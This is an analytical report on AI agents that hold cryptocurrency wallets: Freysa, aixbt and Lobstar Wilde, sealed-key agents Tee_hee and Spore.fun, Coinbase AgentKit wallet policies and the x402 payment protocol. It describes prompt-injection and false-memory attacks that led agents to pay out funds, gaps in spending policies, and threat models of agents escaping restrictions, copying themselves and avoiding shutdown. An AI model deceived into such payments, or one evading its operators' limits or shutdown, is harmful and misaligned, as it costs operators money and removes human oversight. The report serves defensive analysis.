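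Further training worked much better than warnings. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller model that anyone can download, on 2,199 blockchain requests with added false memories and 3,000 ordinary tasks. The success rate of 121 test attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still completed 87.1% of normal tasks. But these tasks had only one step, and the model had trained on the same general kind of attack. An attacker who knows about the training can look for a different approach, as Freysa's players did for a week.

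AI companies have replaced all four of the benchmark's main models since 2025, so the exact rates do not apply to the agents of late 2026. But the benchmark still shows that a newer model can be far safer against a familiar attack and almost as exposed to a less familiar one. From Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 75% to 2%, while that of false memories barely changed. In 2026, Algithami still listed prompt injection among the main threats to agents that make transactions, and proposed a common set of tests for their safety. Without such tests, an operator has little basis for trusting a new model with a large balance just because it resists the attacks used against an older one.

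### What limits and approval would cost

A natural reply is that none of these agents should have been able to spend so much alone. A limit on each payment, enforced by the wallet's code, would indeed have made a large difference. Suppose the limit had been $500:

| Agent | What it paid out | With a limit of $500 per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Freysa | $47,316 | $500 for each successful message |
| aixbt | about $100,000 | $1,000, if each reply triggered one payment |
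| Lobstar Wilde | tokens quoted at $441,000 | $500 worth of tokens |

An attacker could repeat a trick that works, so an agent also needs a daily limit. Freysa's rising fee would have passed $500 within 14 more messages and made further attempts unprofitable, but most agents charge no such fee. Even with a daily limit of $100, an agent that holds $50,000 would lose everything in 500 days if nobody noticed the attacker.

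Memecoins make limits harder to set. The wallet needs a price to calculate whether 53 million LOBSTAR is worth more than $500, and anyone can move the price of a thinly traded token. A limit on payments also does not stop an agent from making bad trades, because every purchase could be within the limit. The ElizaOS researchers point out that an attacker could use many fake accounts to praise a token, wait for an agent to buy it and then sell.

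A spending limit makes an agent less independent. An agent with a $500 limit cannot make a $2,000 payment for a server, however good the reason, until somebody raises the limit. Whoever can raise it has the final say over the money. If the operator changes the limit from the same dashboard that directs the agent, an intruder who gets into that dashboard, as aixbt's did, can change it too.

A stricter rule would allow payments only to approved addresses. This would have protected the ElizaOS user whose transfer went to the wrong address. But it would also have stopped Lobstar Wilde from tipping strangers, and an agent that hires other agents could pay only those its operator had already chosen.

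Human approval covers more cases, because a person can notice that a payment makes no sense even if it breaks no fixed rule. It has to come from the wallet, though, and not from an instruction to the model. In the benchmark, a system prompt that told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to ask for confirmation still let 40% of the false-memory attacks through. The same instruction also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that the agents completed without an attack:

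| Model | Tasks completed with the default prompt | Tasks completed when told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 93% | 75% |

The benchmark probably exaggerates the drawback, since the agents seem to have had nobody to answer their questions. A real operator would reply, but perhaps not for hours. An agent that needs approval cannot pay for anything while its operator is asleep, or trade at a price that lasts a few minutes. An operator who has approved a hundred small tips may approve the next one without reading the amount.

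The researchers suggest asking for confirmation by email or phone, so that an attacker who controls only the agent's messages can't approve a payment. But they regard manual approval as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Operators can reduce the burden by requiring approval only above a certain amount. Lobstar Wilde could then still have sent its $300 tips on its own, but the transfer of 53 million tokens would have needed Pash's approval.

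## Tee_hee and Spore.fun, whose operators could not read the keys

Andy Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallet and chose which of the model's drafts to post, so the bot's followers had to take his word for how much of its behaviour came from the model. In October 2024 a group of developers built Tee_hee, which was supposed to remove the need for such trust, and sealed its passwords and wallet key inside hardware that kept the developers from reading them. Two months later, Spore.fun applied the same idea to agents that were meant to pay for their own hosting and create successors. Sealed keys made it much harder for operators to take an agent's money, but they could still switch the agent off.

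### A password that nobody knows

Nous Research, a company that develops AI models, built Tee_hee with people from Teleport, a project of the blockchain research company Flashbots. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* gives Truth Terminal as an example of what the builders wanted to avoid, because a person copied that model's output into X and nobody else could tell whether that person had changed it. A promise to forget the account's password would not have helped, because nobody can check whether a person has forgotten something.

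The developers therefore ran Tee_hee in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is designed to let a program keep passwords and keys hidden even from the machine's owner.

The sealed program generated a new key for the wallet, so no person had ever seen it. The X account was harder to hand over because a person had set it up and knew its password, and X lets people back into an account by email, by phone or through connected apps. The program therefore replaced the passwords for the account and its email address with new ones it generated, then closed the other ways in. From then on, it posted every 30 minutes.

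### Proof from the chip

Outsiders also needed evidence that the program had really done this. Remote attestation provides it, in the form of a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running:

1. As the software loads, the chip computes hashes of it, the short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code.
2. The program can add a short text of its own.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints and the text with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, in this case Intel.
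4. Anyone can check the signature, compare the fingerprints with those of the published code, and read the code to see what it does with passwords and keys.

Tee_hee's program changed the passwords and then immediately produced an attestation containing the name of the X account. Because the published code produced this attestation only after taking over the account, a valid one was good evidence that the developers had locked themselves out.

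Phala, whose software set up the sealed machine, goes through these checks in *truth of AI Agent* and acknowledges some gaps. Anyone could inspect Tee_hee's operating system, but no one could yet rebuild it from its source code and get the same fingerprint. Phala also prints four records of what the machine loaded. Two contain only zeros, the value Phala's code gives an empty record, so they offered no evidence about how the system had started.

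The configuration file that named Tee_hee's program contained secret credentials, so the developers could not publish it. Phala instead used a zero-knowledge proof, which can prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The proof showed that the hidden file had the right fingerprint and included the line naming the right program. It did not reveal the other lines, and settings in such a file can change what a program does.

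The largest gap was that the language model ran outside the TEE. Tee_hee's program sent its requests through OpenRouter, a company that passes them on to model providers, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. If someone at OpenRouter had replaced the model's reply, the sealed program would have posted the replacement, and the attestation would have looked the same.

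Attestation also reveals little about whose ideas an agent is posting. A sealed program could pass every check while publishing jokes a person had written in advance. The hardware can show only that nobody changed the program after launch, and the machine's owner still has some influence. Allen and colleagues describe attacks in which the owner interrupts a sealed program and restores an earlier state, which erases everything the program has stored since. An owner who disliked an agent's decision might rewind it and supply different inputs, much as Ayrey could ask for another draft. Groups of sealed machines can guard against this by tracking one another's latest state, but Tee_hee ran on a single machine.

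| Claim about Tee_hee | What an outsider had to trust |
|---|---|
| The developers did not know the X password during the first week | The chip, the published code and the hidden settings |
| No person had a copy of the wallet key | The chip, the published code and the hidden settings |
| The posts were the model's unaltered output | OpenRouter and the model provider |
| The agent would keep running | The developers, who could turn off the machine |

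### Seven days of independence

The developers were locked out of the X account for only seven days after launch. The program was then to print the credentials where the administrator could read them, so that a person could recover the account or pass it to another AI. The project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), lists an irreversible transfer of control as a core requirement for true autonomy. Allowing recovery contradicts that requirement, but it was a sensible precaution for an experimental program that posted in public without review.

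The wallet's key, by contrast, was never supposed to leave the TEE. The developers could still "pull the power plug", as they put it, which would have stopped Tee_hee from spending its ether but would not have given them the ether. If the only copy of the key had been lost with the machine, nobody could have spent the ether again.

As with Truth Terminal, speculators arrived at once. Tee_hee's first post gave its wallet address, according to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme*. In Phala's timeline, the developers introduced the agent at 4:11 p.m. on 29 October 2024, and someone created a memecoin named TEE at 4:45. Within hours the coin had a quoted value of $45 million. (Phala gives the time as noon that day, before the agent existed, and probably means midnight.)

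Nous Research said that the agent had no connection with any token. Attestation can support the claim that Tee_hee's program did not create the coin, but it cannot show what a developer or a developer's friend did from an ordinary wallet. Phala therefore goes too far in claiming that the attestation makes Nous Research's statement easy to verify. The $45 million was not Tee_hee's money. Nous Research designed the agent to send and receive ether but describes no way for it to earn any.

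### Agents that had to earn their keep

Marvin Tong and colleagues at Phala launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 in an attempt to give an income to an agent whose operators could not read its keys. Hu and Rong studied it for *Spore in the Wild* (2025) by reading the original agent's posts, tracing transactions and interviewing core developers.

Each agent ran on the ElizaOS framework inside a TEE on Phala's hosting network. It launched a memecoin on Pump.fun and was supposed to pay for its hosting from its own funds. Phala required a valuation of $500,000 before an agent could "reproduce", which meant launching a child with a slightly altered copy of its settings, such as how often it posted. An agent that did not reach the target within a set period, for example 14 days, was to shut down and leave its remaining money to a common fund. People could trade the coins and talk to the agents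 on X, but only an AI was supposed to create another AI.

The original agent produced two children, Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 all 13 descendants had stopped, but the original was still running. Its coin had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

At $1,000 a month for a server and a model, that balance could pay for more than nine years, if the agent could spend all of it. Hu and Rong do not break the balance down, and a balance held in the agent's own memecoin would buy much less. They report that the agents' self-funding worked as designed but give no figures for what any agent paid. Phala created the experiment, ran the hosting and supplied data for the study, so independent accounts would be stronger evidence.

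One survivor out of 14 is also a poor record for a design based on self-support. The original attracted curious traders because it was the first of its kind, an advantage its descendants could not inherit. Breeding depended on a coin's price, so the rules selected for agents that attracted speculators and did not require them to do anything a customer would pay for more than once.

### What people did at Spore.fun

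The developers had to intervene to keep the experiment going. Snipers watched the public wallet used to pay for launches. Whenever a parent tried to launch a child's coin, the snipers bought the cheapest coins in the same block, before ordinary buyers could. Hu and Rong write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1". They probably mean the first attempts to launch children, since the original agent survived.

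The developers responded with new code that spread the money across seven launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this amounted to a scam announced in advance. In the next version, the agent created candidate coins, abandoned any with suspicious early buying, and published a coin's address only once the buying looked normal. Hu and Rong compare the contest to an evolutionary arms race between predators and prey, though people wrote the agents' adaptations. So the developers could change the code that later agents ran, even if they could not read the keys.

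The most striking claim of independence concerns Adam and Eve, which started with identical code. When a developer proposed adding "community DNA", or traits suggested by people, to their children, Adam's account posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve's welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination", but they also explain that each post came from a language model working from a different memory of past conversations, without conscious intent.

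The memories may well have caused the difference, but one reply from each agent is not enough to show it. A model's output is partly random, so two agents with identical memories could also have disagreed. A better test would have asked each agent the question many times, then swapped their memories and asked again. It was also a person, Tong, who turned the posts into policy. His memo gave Adam's descendants fast launches without protection from snipers. It gave Eve's descendants rules that allowed human proposals and capped each person's contribution.

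Outsiders also influenced the agents without changing the code. Users repeated an insult so often that the original agent's posts began to echo it. A developer interviewed for another study recalled that attackers filled an agent's feed with messages about "Betty's token" until its output referred to the token as the agent's own. The TEE kept the machine's owner from editing the memory, but the program still stored whatever strangers wrote.

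### Who could still stop or change the agents

| Dependency | Tee_hee | Spore.fun |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | One machine that the developers could unplug | Phala's hosting network, with a kill switch |
| Model | OpenRouter and the provider behind it | A model that ran on Phala's network |
| Audience | An X account | X accounts |
| Chips | Intel | The makers of the network's TEE chips |
| Code | The administrator could move the X account to a new program after a week | Developers rewrote the launch procedure between generations |

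Descriptions of Spore.fun's kill switch differ. One developer said the server automatically stopped an agent if its coin's market capitalisation fell for two weeks. People chose that rule, but the market determined which agents it stopped. Hu and Rong write that the developers could end any agent at will. If so, the agents ran only as long as the developers allowed them to.

X had a similar power. If it had suspended the original agent, the agent would still have had its key but would have lost its main way of attracting buyers. From January to April 2025 the agent posted 17,214 times, more than 94% of them replies, and its average of about 143 posts a day was far below X's limit of 2,400. X's other rules mattered more. Accounts that use its developer tools must keep a verified phone number on record, and in April 2025 X introduced a policy against "inauthentic" accounts and behaviour.

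In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on TEEs, which Flashbots lists as WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Phala had assured readers that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with Tee_hee.

### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who had worked with such agents, mostly developers and founders, and on ten public talks and panels. It found that builders wanted sealed keys mainly because they distrusted people and companies. One interviewee pointed out that if only the agent holds the keys to its tokens, its creator cannot suddenly sell them all. Another said that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody can hijack it. A third liked the idea of an agent that carries out a group's decisions without anyone having to wake at 3 a.m. to sign a payment.

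Sealed keys and attestation can provide some of this. Buyers of ai16z's token, for example, had no reliable way to check whether software or people managed the fund, and an attested agent could have given them evidence. Another interviewee's belief that AIs will not trick people the way humans do has much less support. A sealed key also would not have prevented Freysa's model from releasing its prize or Lobstar Wilde from giving away its tokens, since the agent itself made the payment in both cases.

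Hu and colleagues observe that a seal that keeps out a dishonest operator also keeps out an honest one who wants to fix a fault. An emergency switch solves that problem, but then everyone has to trust whoever controls it. The study's interviews are good evidence of what builders want, but its introduction is less reliable about what agents had done, since it describes Truth Terminal as independently managing its own wallet and ai16z as fully managed by an agent.

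Allen and colleagues object to the simpler advertising claim that a wallet is enough by itself to make an agent autonomous, arguing that it adds neither decision-making autonomy nor execution autonomy. They accept the narrower claim that a blockchain can process an agent's payments on the same terms as a person's and make them hard to block.

Nous Research argues in its post that an agent without an attestation is only "a sophisticated puppet", whatever accounts it has. Execution autonomy includes resistance to both tampering and shutdown. Sealing the key adds resistance to tampering, which an ordinary wallet lacks. Tee_hee had a good deal of resistance to tampering, at least for a week, but almost none to shutdown.

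Hu and colleagues define sovereignty more strictly, requiring that no higher power can override an agent's decisions. By that standard, neither Tee_hee nor the Spore.fun agents were sovereign. Hu and Rong themselves conclude that such sovereignty will remain "provisional" as long as agents depend on services that others control. One interviewee, a game developer, said most current agents would collapse if somebody cut off their data or their access to outside services.

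### Agents that nobody could stop

Those dependencies could weaken. Some networks let many small providers rent out computers for cryptocurrency, and anyone can download a capable open model, so an agent that used both would not depend on a single host or model company. Hu and colleagues argue that it could run for as long as it could pay. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "near-term possibility" for AI systems to sustain and extend their own operation without people. Spore.fun's results suggest that finding a steady income may be harder than finding a host. But its agents relied on memecoins for income, and a more capable agent might be able to sell useful work.

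Allen and colleagues' "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" could arise if somebody deployed one deliberately, perhaps with malicious intent, or if an agent built for ordinary work escaped its restrictions and copied itself elsewhere. In the tests the survey cites, models had not yet managed the whole process of copying themselves to outside computers, partly because of identity checks. The survey also warns of instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. Spore.fun is not evidence of this tendency, since its designers wrote survival and reproduction into the rules.

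The survey suggests spending caps and circuit breakers, which suspend an agent's permissions if its spending suddenly jumps. These would help with a well-meant agent that malfunctions, but a malicious developer would leave them out. Stablecoin issuers can still freeze the stablecoins of an agent without these safeguards, though it could hold ether or bitcoin instead.

Hu and colleagues discuss a reputation system in which hosting networks could restrict or reject agents with a bad record. Allen and colleagues object that a bad reputation forms only after the harm, and that it is hard to link to an anonymous operator. A developer also told Hu and colleagues that it is very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not restart elsewhere.

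### Who is the operator?

If such an agent broke the law, a court would need somebody to hold responsible. Allen and colleagues examine the problem through 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency. The guidance counted "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, which have regulatory duties, but not "users". An agent that keeps its own keys and pays other agents directly can also avoid converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, which is where most regulation applies.

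On this reading, an agent that spends its own ether on a server looks like a user. One that took coins from customers and passed them on for a fee would look more like a money transmitter. FinCEN's 2019 guidance extended that category to anonymising mixers, services that pool many people's coins to hide where each payment came from. According to the survey, this guidance was the legal basis for the US prosecution of Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash. The argument there concerns maintaining a service, which may amount to running a regulated business, rather than writing a smart contract that nobody can change.

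An agent complicates that argument because it might fund, launch and maintain a service itself. Allen and colleagues write that if no person directs the agent's transactions, it is unclear whom the law would apply to. Hu and colleagues write that it could be the original developer, the owners of the computers, the holders of a related token or nobody. A legal owner such as Ayrey's planned Truth Collective would at least give a court an organisation to name.

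People were usually still involved in running the agents of 2024 and 2025. One developer told Hu and colleagues that his team had not launched its agent's coin, but "we control its liveliness, so legally we remain responsible". That is his opinion and not a ruling, but it fits the emphasis on who keeps a service running. Phala's team hosted Spore.fun's agents, rewrote their code and could stop them, so it would be an obvious candidate for the operator. If a developer had given up the keys, the power to update the code and any control over the hosting, a court might still punish that person for launching the agent, but ordering them to stop it would achieve nothing.

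## Coinbase AgentKit, which gives developers wallets for agents

Since November 2024, the US exchange Coinbase has offered AgentKit, a toolkit for developers who only need an agent that can pay for things. It can give an agent a working wallet within minutes. Tee_hee's developers built their own sealed machine to keep a wallet's key out of everyone's reach. AgentKit's default wallet also keeps its key in sealed hardware, but the developer can export a copy, and Coinbase can refuse to sign transactions.

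### Setting up an agent

AgentKit is code that connects a language model to a wallet. Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) lists OpenAI's models, Claude and Llama among those AgentKit works with. According to Coinbase's *Wallet Management*, the agent gets three tools by default, which show the wallet's details, show its balance and send money. The developer can add others, for example to swap tokens or create new ones.

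At the launch, Coinbase promised that developers could have an agent running in less than five minutes. The developer enters one command, picks a blockchain and one of five kinds of wallet, and pastes in credentials for Coinbase and a model provider. Five minutes is believable for someone who already has both accounts. But Base's setup guide ends with an agent on a test network, where coins have no value, so someone still has to send the agent real money before it can buy anything.

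The Coinbase account and credentials are free. The developer pays for the model's output and usually pays network fees. US-based developers earn 3.35% on the USDC they keep in these wallets, according to Coinbase. If that is a yearly rate, $50,000 earns $1,675 a year, and covering a bill of $1,000 a month for a server and a model would take about $358,000.

Coinbase asks developers who use AgentKit for little identification. Coinbase's *Initial setup* requires incorporation certificates, proof of address and details of a company's owners only for custodial services, in which Coinbase holds or moves the money. It classes AgentKit's default wallet as non-custodial, so the developer only has to sign up for an account. The agent needs no identity of its own because it uses the developer's credentials. A developer can also skip Coinbase's wallets and give AgentKit a private key from any other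 software. AgentKit therefore makes it more convenient to give an agent a wallet, but developers could already do so without it.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose an agent that holds USDC has to pay a data supplier $20 from the default wallet.

1. The model's output calls the tool for sending money and gives the currency, the amount and the supplier's address.
2. AgentKit builds the transaction. The USDC contract counts in millionths of a dollar, so 20 becomes 20,000,000.
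3. The developer's server sends the transaction to Coinbase, along with an API key (a password for software) and a second credential, the Wallet Secret.
4. Coinbase's system checks the transaction against the developer's policy, if there is one, and against the US sanctions list.
5. A trusted execution environment on Amazon's servers decrypts the private key and signs. According to Coinbase's *Security*, the unencrypted key never leaves this environment.
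6. The network confirms the signed transaction, and the model's next input includes the result.

Algithami divides this process into six stages (observing, reasoning, planning, authorising, executing and verifying) and lists what can go wrong at each. An attacker can plant false prices or malicious instructions in what the agent reads. The model may misinterpret accurate information, or plan a trade without allowing for how far it will move the price. At the execution stage, a thief may have stolen the credentials. Finally, an agent that doesn't check whether a payment went through may pay twice.

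Authorisation is the last chance to catch a mistake from any of the earlier stages, so the policy matters a great deal. But the sample set-up in *Wallet Management* contains no policy, so a developer who copies it gets an agent that can spend everything in its wallet.

### What a policy checks

Starr, Dalal and Jayakumaran (2025) announced wallet policies in June 2025 in *CDP Wallet Policies*, using the theft from aixbt to explain why agents needed them. A policy is a list of rules that accept or reject requests based on certain conditions, such as whether the recipient is on a list. The system applies the first rule that matches a request and rejects the request if none match. According to Coinbase's *Policy Engine*, the system applies rules for a whole project before rules for a single account. A loose project-wide rule can therefore let through a payment that the account's own rule would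 have stopped.

A rule that limits a transaction's "value" field to 1 ether does not limit USDC payments. A payment in ether has the recipient in the "to" field and the amount in the "value" field. A payment in USDC is a message to the USDC contract, so its "to" field contains the contract's address, its "value" is zero, and the actual recipient and amount are in the attached data.

The same problem affects a sample list of approved addresses in Coinbase's *EVM Policies*. One of the two addresses is the USDC contract on Base, so a wallet using this rule unchanged would sign a payment of any amount of USDC to anyone. Coinbase offers tests that close the gap. One checks the attached data, and another limits the total dollar value, across all currencies, that can leave the wallet in one transaction.

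Starr and colleagues also mention "daily value ceilings", but the tests in the *Policy Engine* reference check each transaction separately and keep no running total. Coinbase's *SpendControls* describes separate limits that include a total over a period such as 24 hours. These limits apply to payments through x402, a way for programs to pay over the web. They run in the developer's own software, so someone who stole the credentials could avoid them by sending requests straight to Coinbase.

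A developer can also keep the agent from changing its own policy, because an API key needs a special permission to do that.

### Is it self-custody?

Self-custody ordinarily means holding the private key oneself instead of leaving it with a company. Coinbase uses the term more loosely. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) claim "true self-custody" for a newer line of Coinbase wallets for agents. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes one of them as a "self-custody wallet controlled by the agent", but also lists as a security feature that private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure. The agent never has the key, so it does not have self-custody in the ordinary sense.

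Coinbase has a better case for the weaker term "non-custodial". In an ordinary exchange account, the company holds the keys and can spend the coins. Coinbase says its staff cannot read the keys in these wallets, and customers can export them. Coinbase's security page offers no attestation for outsiders to check, although Tee_hee's developers published one. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives a different reason, that the user controls the wallet through codes sent by email. This reason is much weaker, because an email code works only as long as Coinbase accepts it.

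| Wallet | Where the key is | Who can export it | Who can refuse to sign | If the account closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the developer's server | On that server | Anyone who can read the file | Only the developer | The key still works |
| Coinbase server wallet | In Coinbase's sealed system | The developer, with a suitable API key | Coinbase | A copy made earlier still works |
| Coinbase smart wallet | A contract holds the funds; the owner's key is usually in the sealed system | The developer, as above | Coinbase, for the owner's key | A copy of the owner's key still controls the contract |
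| Privy server wallet | With Privy, a wallet company | AgentKit's export function returns access details, not the private key | Privy | Depends on Privy |
| Coinbase Agentic Wallet | In Coinbase's sealed system | Probably the person who controls the email address, as with Coinbase's other user wallets | Coinbase | A copy made earlier would still work |

AgentKit's fifth option is a Privy wallet that belongs to a user, who delegates signing to the agent.

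The last column matters most for an agent that is supposed to keep its money. Coinbase's *Import and export* explains how to export a key but gives no procedure for a closed account. Stripe's June 2026 terms for similar wallets make the user responsible for exporting the keys before losing access. A careful developer would assume the same about Coinbase and copy the keys in advance.

Exporting a key to guard against Coinbase makes the wallet more vulnerable to theft, however. Coinbase's rules and sanctions checks apply only to requests that go through Coinbase, so they don't stop anyone who gets hold of a copy of the key.

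Algithami also warns about concentration, where many agents depend on a few companies. An outage at Coinbase or Amazon could stop every agent with a default wallet at the same time.

### Limits on the blockchain and split keys

A smart contract can enforce a spending limit without relying on Coinbase's servers. With Coinbase's *Spend Permissions*, most of the money stays in a smart-contract wallet that the operator controls. The operator records on the blockchain that the agent's address may withdraw, for example, 500 USDC a day. The contract rejects any withdrawal that would exceed the limit, even from a thief with the agent's key.

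A spend permission protects the main wallet only if the agent and its attackers can't reach that wallet's credentials. It also has no list of recipients, so the agent can send the money it withdraws to anyone. Spend permissions work on Ethereum and similar blockchains but not on Solana. Coinbase's policies cover both kinds of blockchain and can restrict recipients, so the two methods work well together.

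Another arrangement splits the key into shares. The agent's server might hold one share and a security company another. The two computers produce a signature together without assembling the whole key, so a thief who breaks into only one of them cannot spend the money. WaaP's *Coinbase AgentKit* describes a wallet of this kind that is still under development for AgentKit.

A split key gives less protection when an attacker deceives the agent. The agent's server contributes its share to the harmful payment as usual, so the second company has to notice the problem and refuse. If that company signs everything automatically, its share doesn't protect against this attack. The company could also go out of business or refuse a legitimate payment. If any two of three shares are enough to sign, the operator doesn't depend on that company, provided that the operator can use the third share.

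### How much the operator delegates

An operator can move the same AgentKit agent through Algithami's four levels of delegation, from only reading the ledger to signing alone, by changing its tools and its wallet. The survey's fifth pattern is several agents working together:

| Pattern | How it could look with AgentKit |
|---|---|
| Reading only | The agent can check balances but has no tool for sending money |
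| Preparing transactions | The agent drafts a payment and a person signs it |
| Delegated spending | The agent pays within a policy or a spend permission |
| Autonomous signing | The agent uses a key with no limits |
| Several agents working together | One agent hires or instructs others |

The survey treats groups of agents as a separate pattern because they can fail together. If ten agents each have a daily limit of $500, an attacker who deceives one and uses it to mislead the rest can take $5,000 a day. Agents that run on the same model may also fall for the same trick without communicating with each other.

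### Three days under an attacker's control

A worked example shows how much the details of a policy matter. Suppose an agent's wallet holds $50,000 in USDC, and the operator sets three rules:

- The agent can pay only 12 approved suppliers.
- A person must approve any payment above $100.
- Payments without approval cannot exceed $500 in any 24 hours.

The operator would have to build the approval step separately, because the policies for AgentKit's default wallet can only accept or reject. Coinbase's *Web3 policy engine*, for customers of its institutional service, can require approval from several people.

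Now suppose that an attacker fully controls the model's output for 72 hours and also owns one of the 12 approved addresses. The person refuses every request above $100, but nobody notices the smaller payments. The agent sends the attacker five payments of $100, waits 24 hours, and does the same twice more. The loss is

3 × $500 = $1,500

or 3% of the wallet.

A limit that resets at a fixed time each day allows a larger loss. Spend permissions work this way because the allowance renews every period, according to Base's documentation. If the attack begins ten minutes before a reset, the agent can pay out $500 immediately, $500 after the reset, and $500 on each of the next two days, for a total of $2,000 in the same 72 hours.

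| Rules in force | Largest loss in 72 hours |
|---|---|
| $100 per payment, with no daily total | $50,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $1,500 |
| $500 a day, with a reset at a fixed time | $2,000 |
| $500 in any 24 hours, but the person approves one false request for $10,000 | $11,500 |
| Any of these, if the attacker can remove the limits | $50,000 |

If the only limit were on each payment, the agent could empty the wallet in 500 payments. At one payment every ten seconds, that would take 83 minutes.

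An attacker can still steal the $1,500 by keeping every payment below the approval threshold, but the theft then takes at least 15 payments, which gives the operator more chances to notice. The threshold also allows legitimate purchases above the daily limit.

The list of suppliers may help more than either number. If the attacker owns none of the 12 addresses, the agent can still waste $1,500 on unneeded services, but the money goes to honest businesses that might refund it. The list would be much less useful if it included an exchange contract, because the attacker could then sell the agent a worthless token through it.

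All these figures hold only if the limits stay in place. Circle, which issues USDC, offers a competing agent wallet, and its *Quickstart* warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email. The wallet's login codes go to that inbox, so anyone who can read them can log in and change the spending policy. Circle requires a second code to confirm a change, but sends it to the same inbox. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets also use email codes. Coinbase says agents cannot change their limits, but an agent that could read the inbox and use a web browser might be able to log in as its owner.

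### Newer wallets and the missing user numbers

Coinbase has since made agent wallets easier to set up. Reppel and Nickerson announced Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026 and promised a working wallet in under two minutes. The wallets have built-in functions for sending and trading cryptocurrency, and they limit spending per payment and per session. A session limit caps total losses only if the number of sessions is also limited.

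Coinbase pays the network fees for these wallets. As long as it does, a new agent needs no ether and can start with only a few dollars in USDC.

Later products connect agents to money that people already have. Base MCP, which Coinbase launched in May 2026, lets a person's agent make transactions from the person's existing wallet on Base. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools.) Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) quotes the company contrasting it with "siloed agentic wallets that only live in a terminal", a description that fits Coinbase's own product from three months earlier. In June, Coinbase for Agents connected Claude and ChatGPT to people's accounts on the exchange. According to Coinbase's *Changelog*, the user signs in and chooses which portfolios to share. An agent with this kind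 of access spends money from its owner's account instead of holding its own funds.

It is hard to tell how many agents use these wallets. Reppel and Nickerson report more than 50 million transactions through x402 by February 2026, but they don't give the number of wallets. Their total also isn't limited to Coinbase's wallets, because anyone can use x402. Socket's *@coinbase/agentkit* shows about 2,100 downloads a week for one version of the toolkit in late 2025, but one developer may download it many times, and one download can serve thousands of agents.

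Even a count of wallets created would reveal little about use. Coinbase says that creating one takes less than half a second, so a single script could make more than 170,000 in a day at no cost. The number of wallets that sent money to somebody else or received it from them in the past month would be far more informative, but Coinbase's announcements don't include it. Allen and colleagues concluded in August 2026 that cryptocurrency still "lacks significant traction in the payments sector", and asked its supporters for measurements, not just working demonstrations, showing that agents are better off paying with it.

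## x402, a way for programs to pay over the web

In May 2025 Coinbase released x402, a protocol that lets software pay a website for a single request. An agent with a wallet still needs sellers that will take its money, but most companies that sell data or computing online expect customers to open an account and enter a card number first. With x402, the payment is sent inside the web request. By autumn 2026 software had made well over 100 million such payments, but most only moved money between linked addresses.

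### A status code nobody used

A web server's reply to a browser starts with a three-digit status code, such as 404 for "Not Found". The designers of HTTP, the protocol for these exchanges, reserved code 402 for "Payment Required" but never settled how payment would work. Allen and colleagues describe a long series of failed attempts at micropayments. People found it tiring to decide whether each article was worth a few cents, so websites came to rely on advertising. Software can make these decisions quickly, using rules its owner sets once.

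*x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025) gave the HTTP 402 status code a working specification. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, later set up a foundation for the protocol with Coinbase. According to Cloudflare's *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, its customers' sites were sending bots more than a billion 402 replies a day, and the bots had no standard way to respond.

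### One purchase

Suppose an agent needs a market price that a data company sells for one cent.

1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request for the data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the address to pay, the currency, the blockchain and a time limit.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent of USDC from its address to the seller's. A unique number in the authorisation prevents anyone from using it twice.
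4. The software repeats the request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The seller's server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks it, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
6. The USDC contract moves the cent, and the server sends the data with a receipt.

The facilitator pays the network fee, so the agent needs no ether. The facilitator never holds the money, and x402's documentation explains that changing the amount or the recipient would invalidate the signature. It can still refuse a payment. Anyone may run a facilitator, but in the largest independent study, one handled 63.5% of the payments on Base.

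The signature protects the amount but does not guarantee the quality of the data. A card customer who receives rubbish can ask the bank to reverse the charge, but an x402 buyer depends on the seller for a refund. Sellers can also lose out if their software runs the steps in the wrong order. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, collected nine reports of payment faults from the public code of agent projects. One program kept its finished work available after the payment had failed, and another treated a successful authorisation check as if the money had arrived.

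### What the buyer can do without

The buyer doesn't need an account, card or password, and doesn't have to give a name. CoinGecko's *Pay-Per-Use Crypto Data (x402)* offers price data this way, although CoinGecko calls it experimental and steers serious users towards its subscriptions.

The buyer needs a willing seller and USDC, which usually comes from the developer. According to Coinbase's documentation, its facilitator declines payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses, and a seller can choose a private facilitator that asks buyers for identification.

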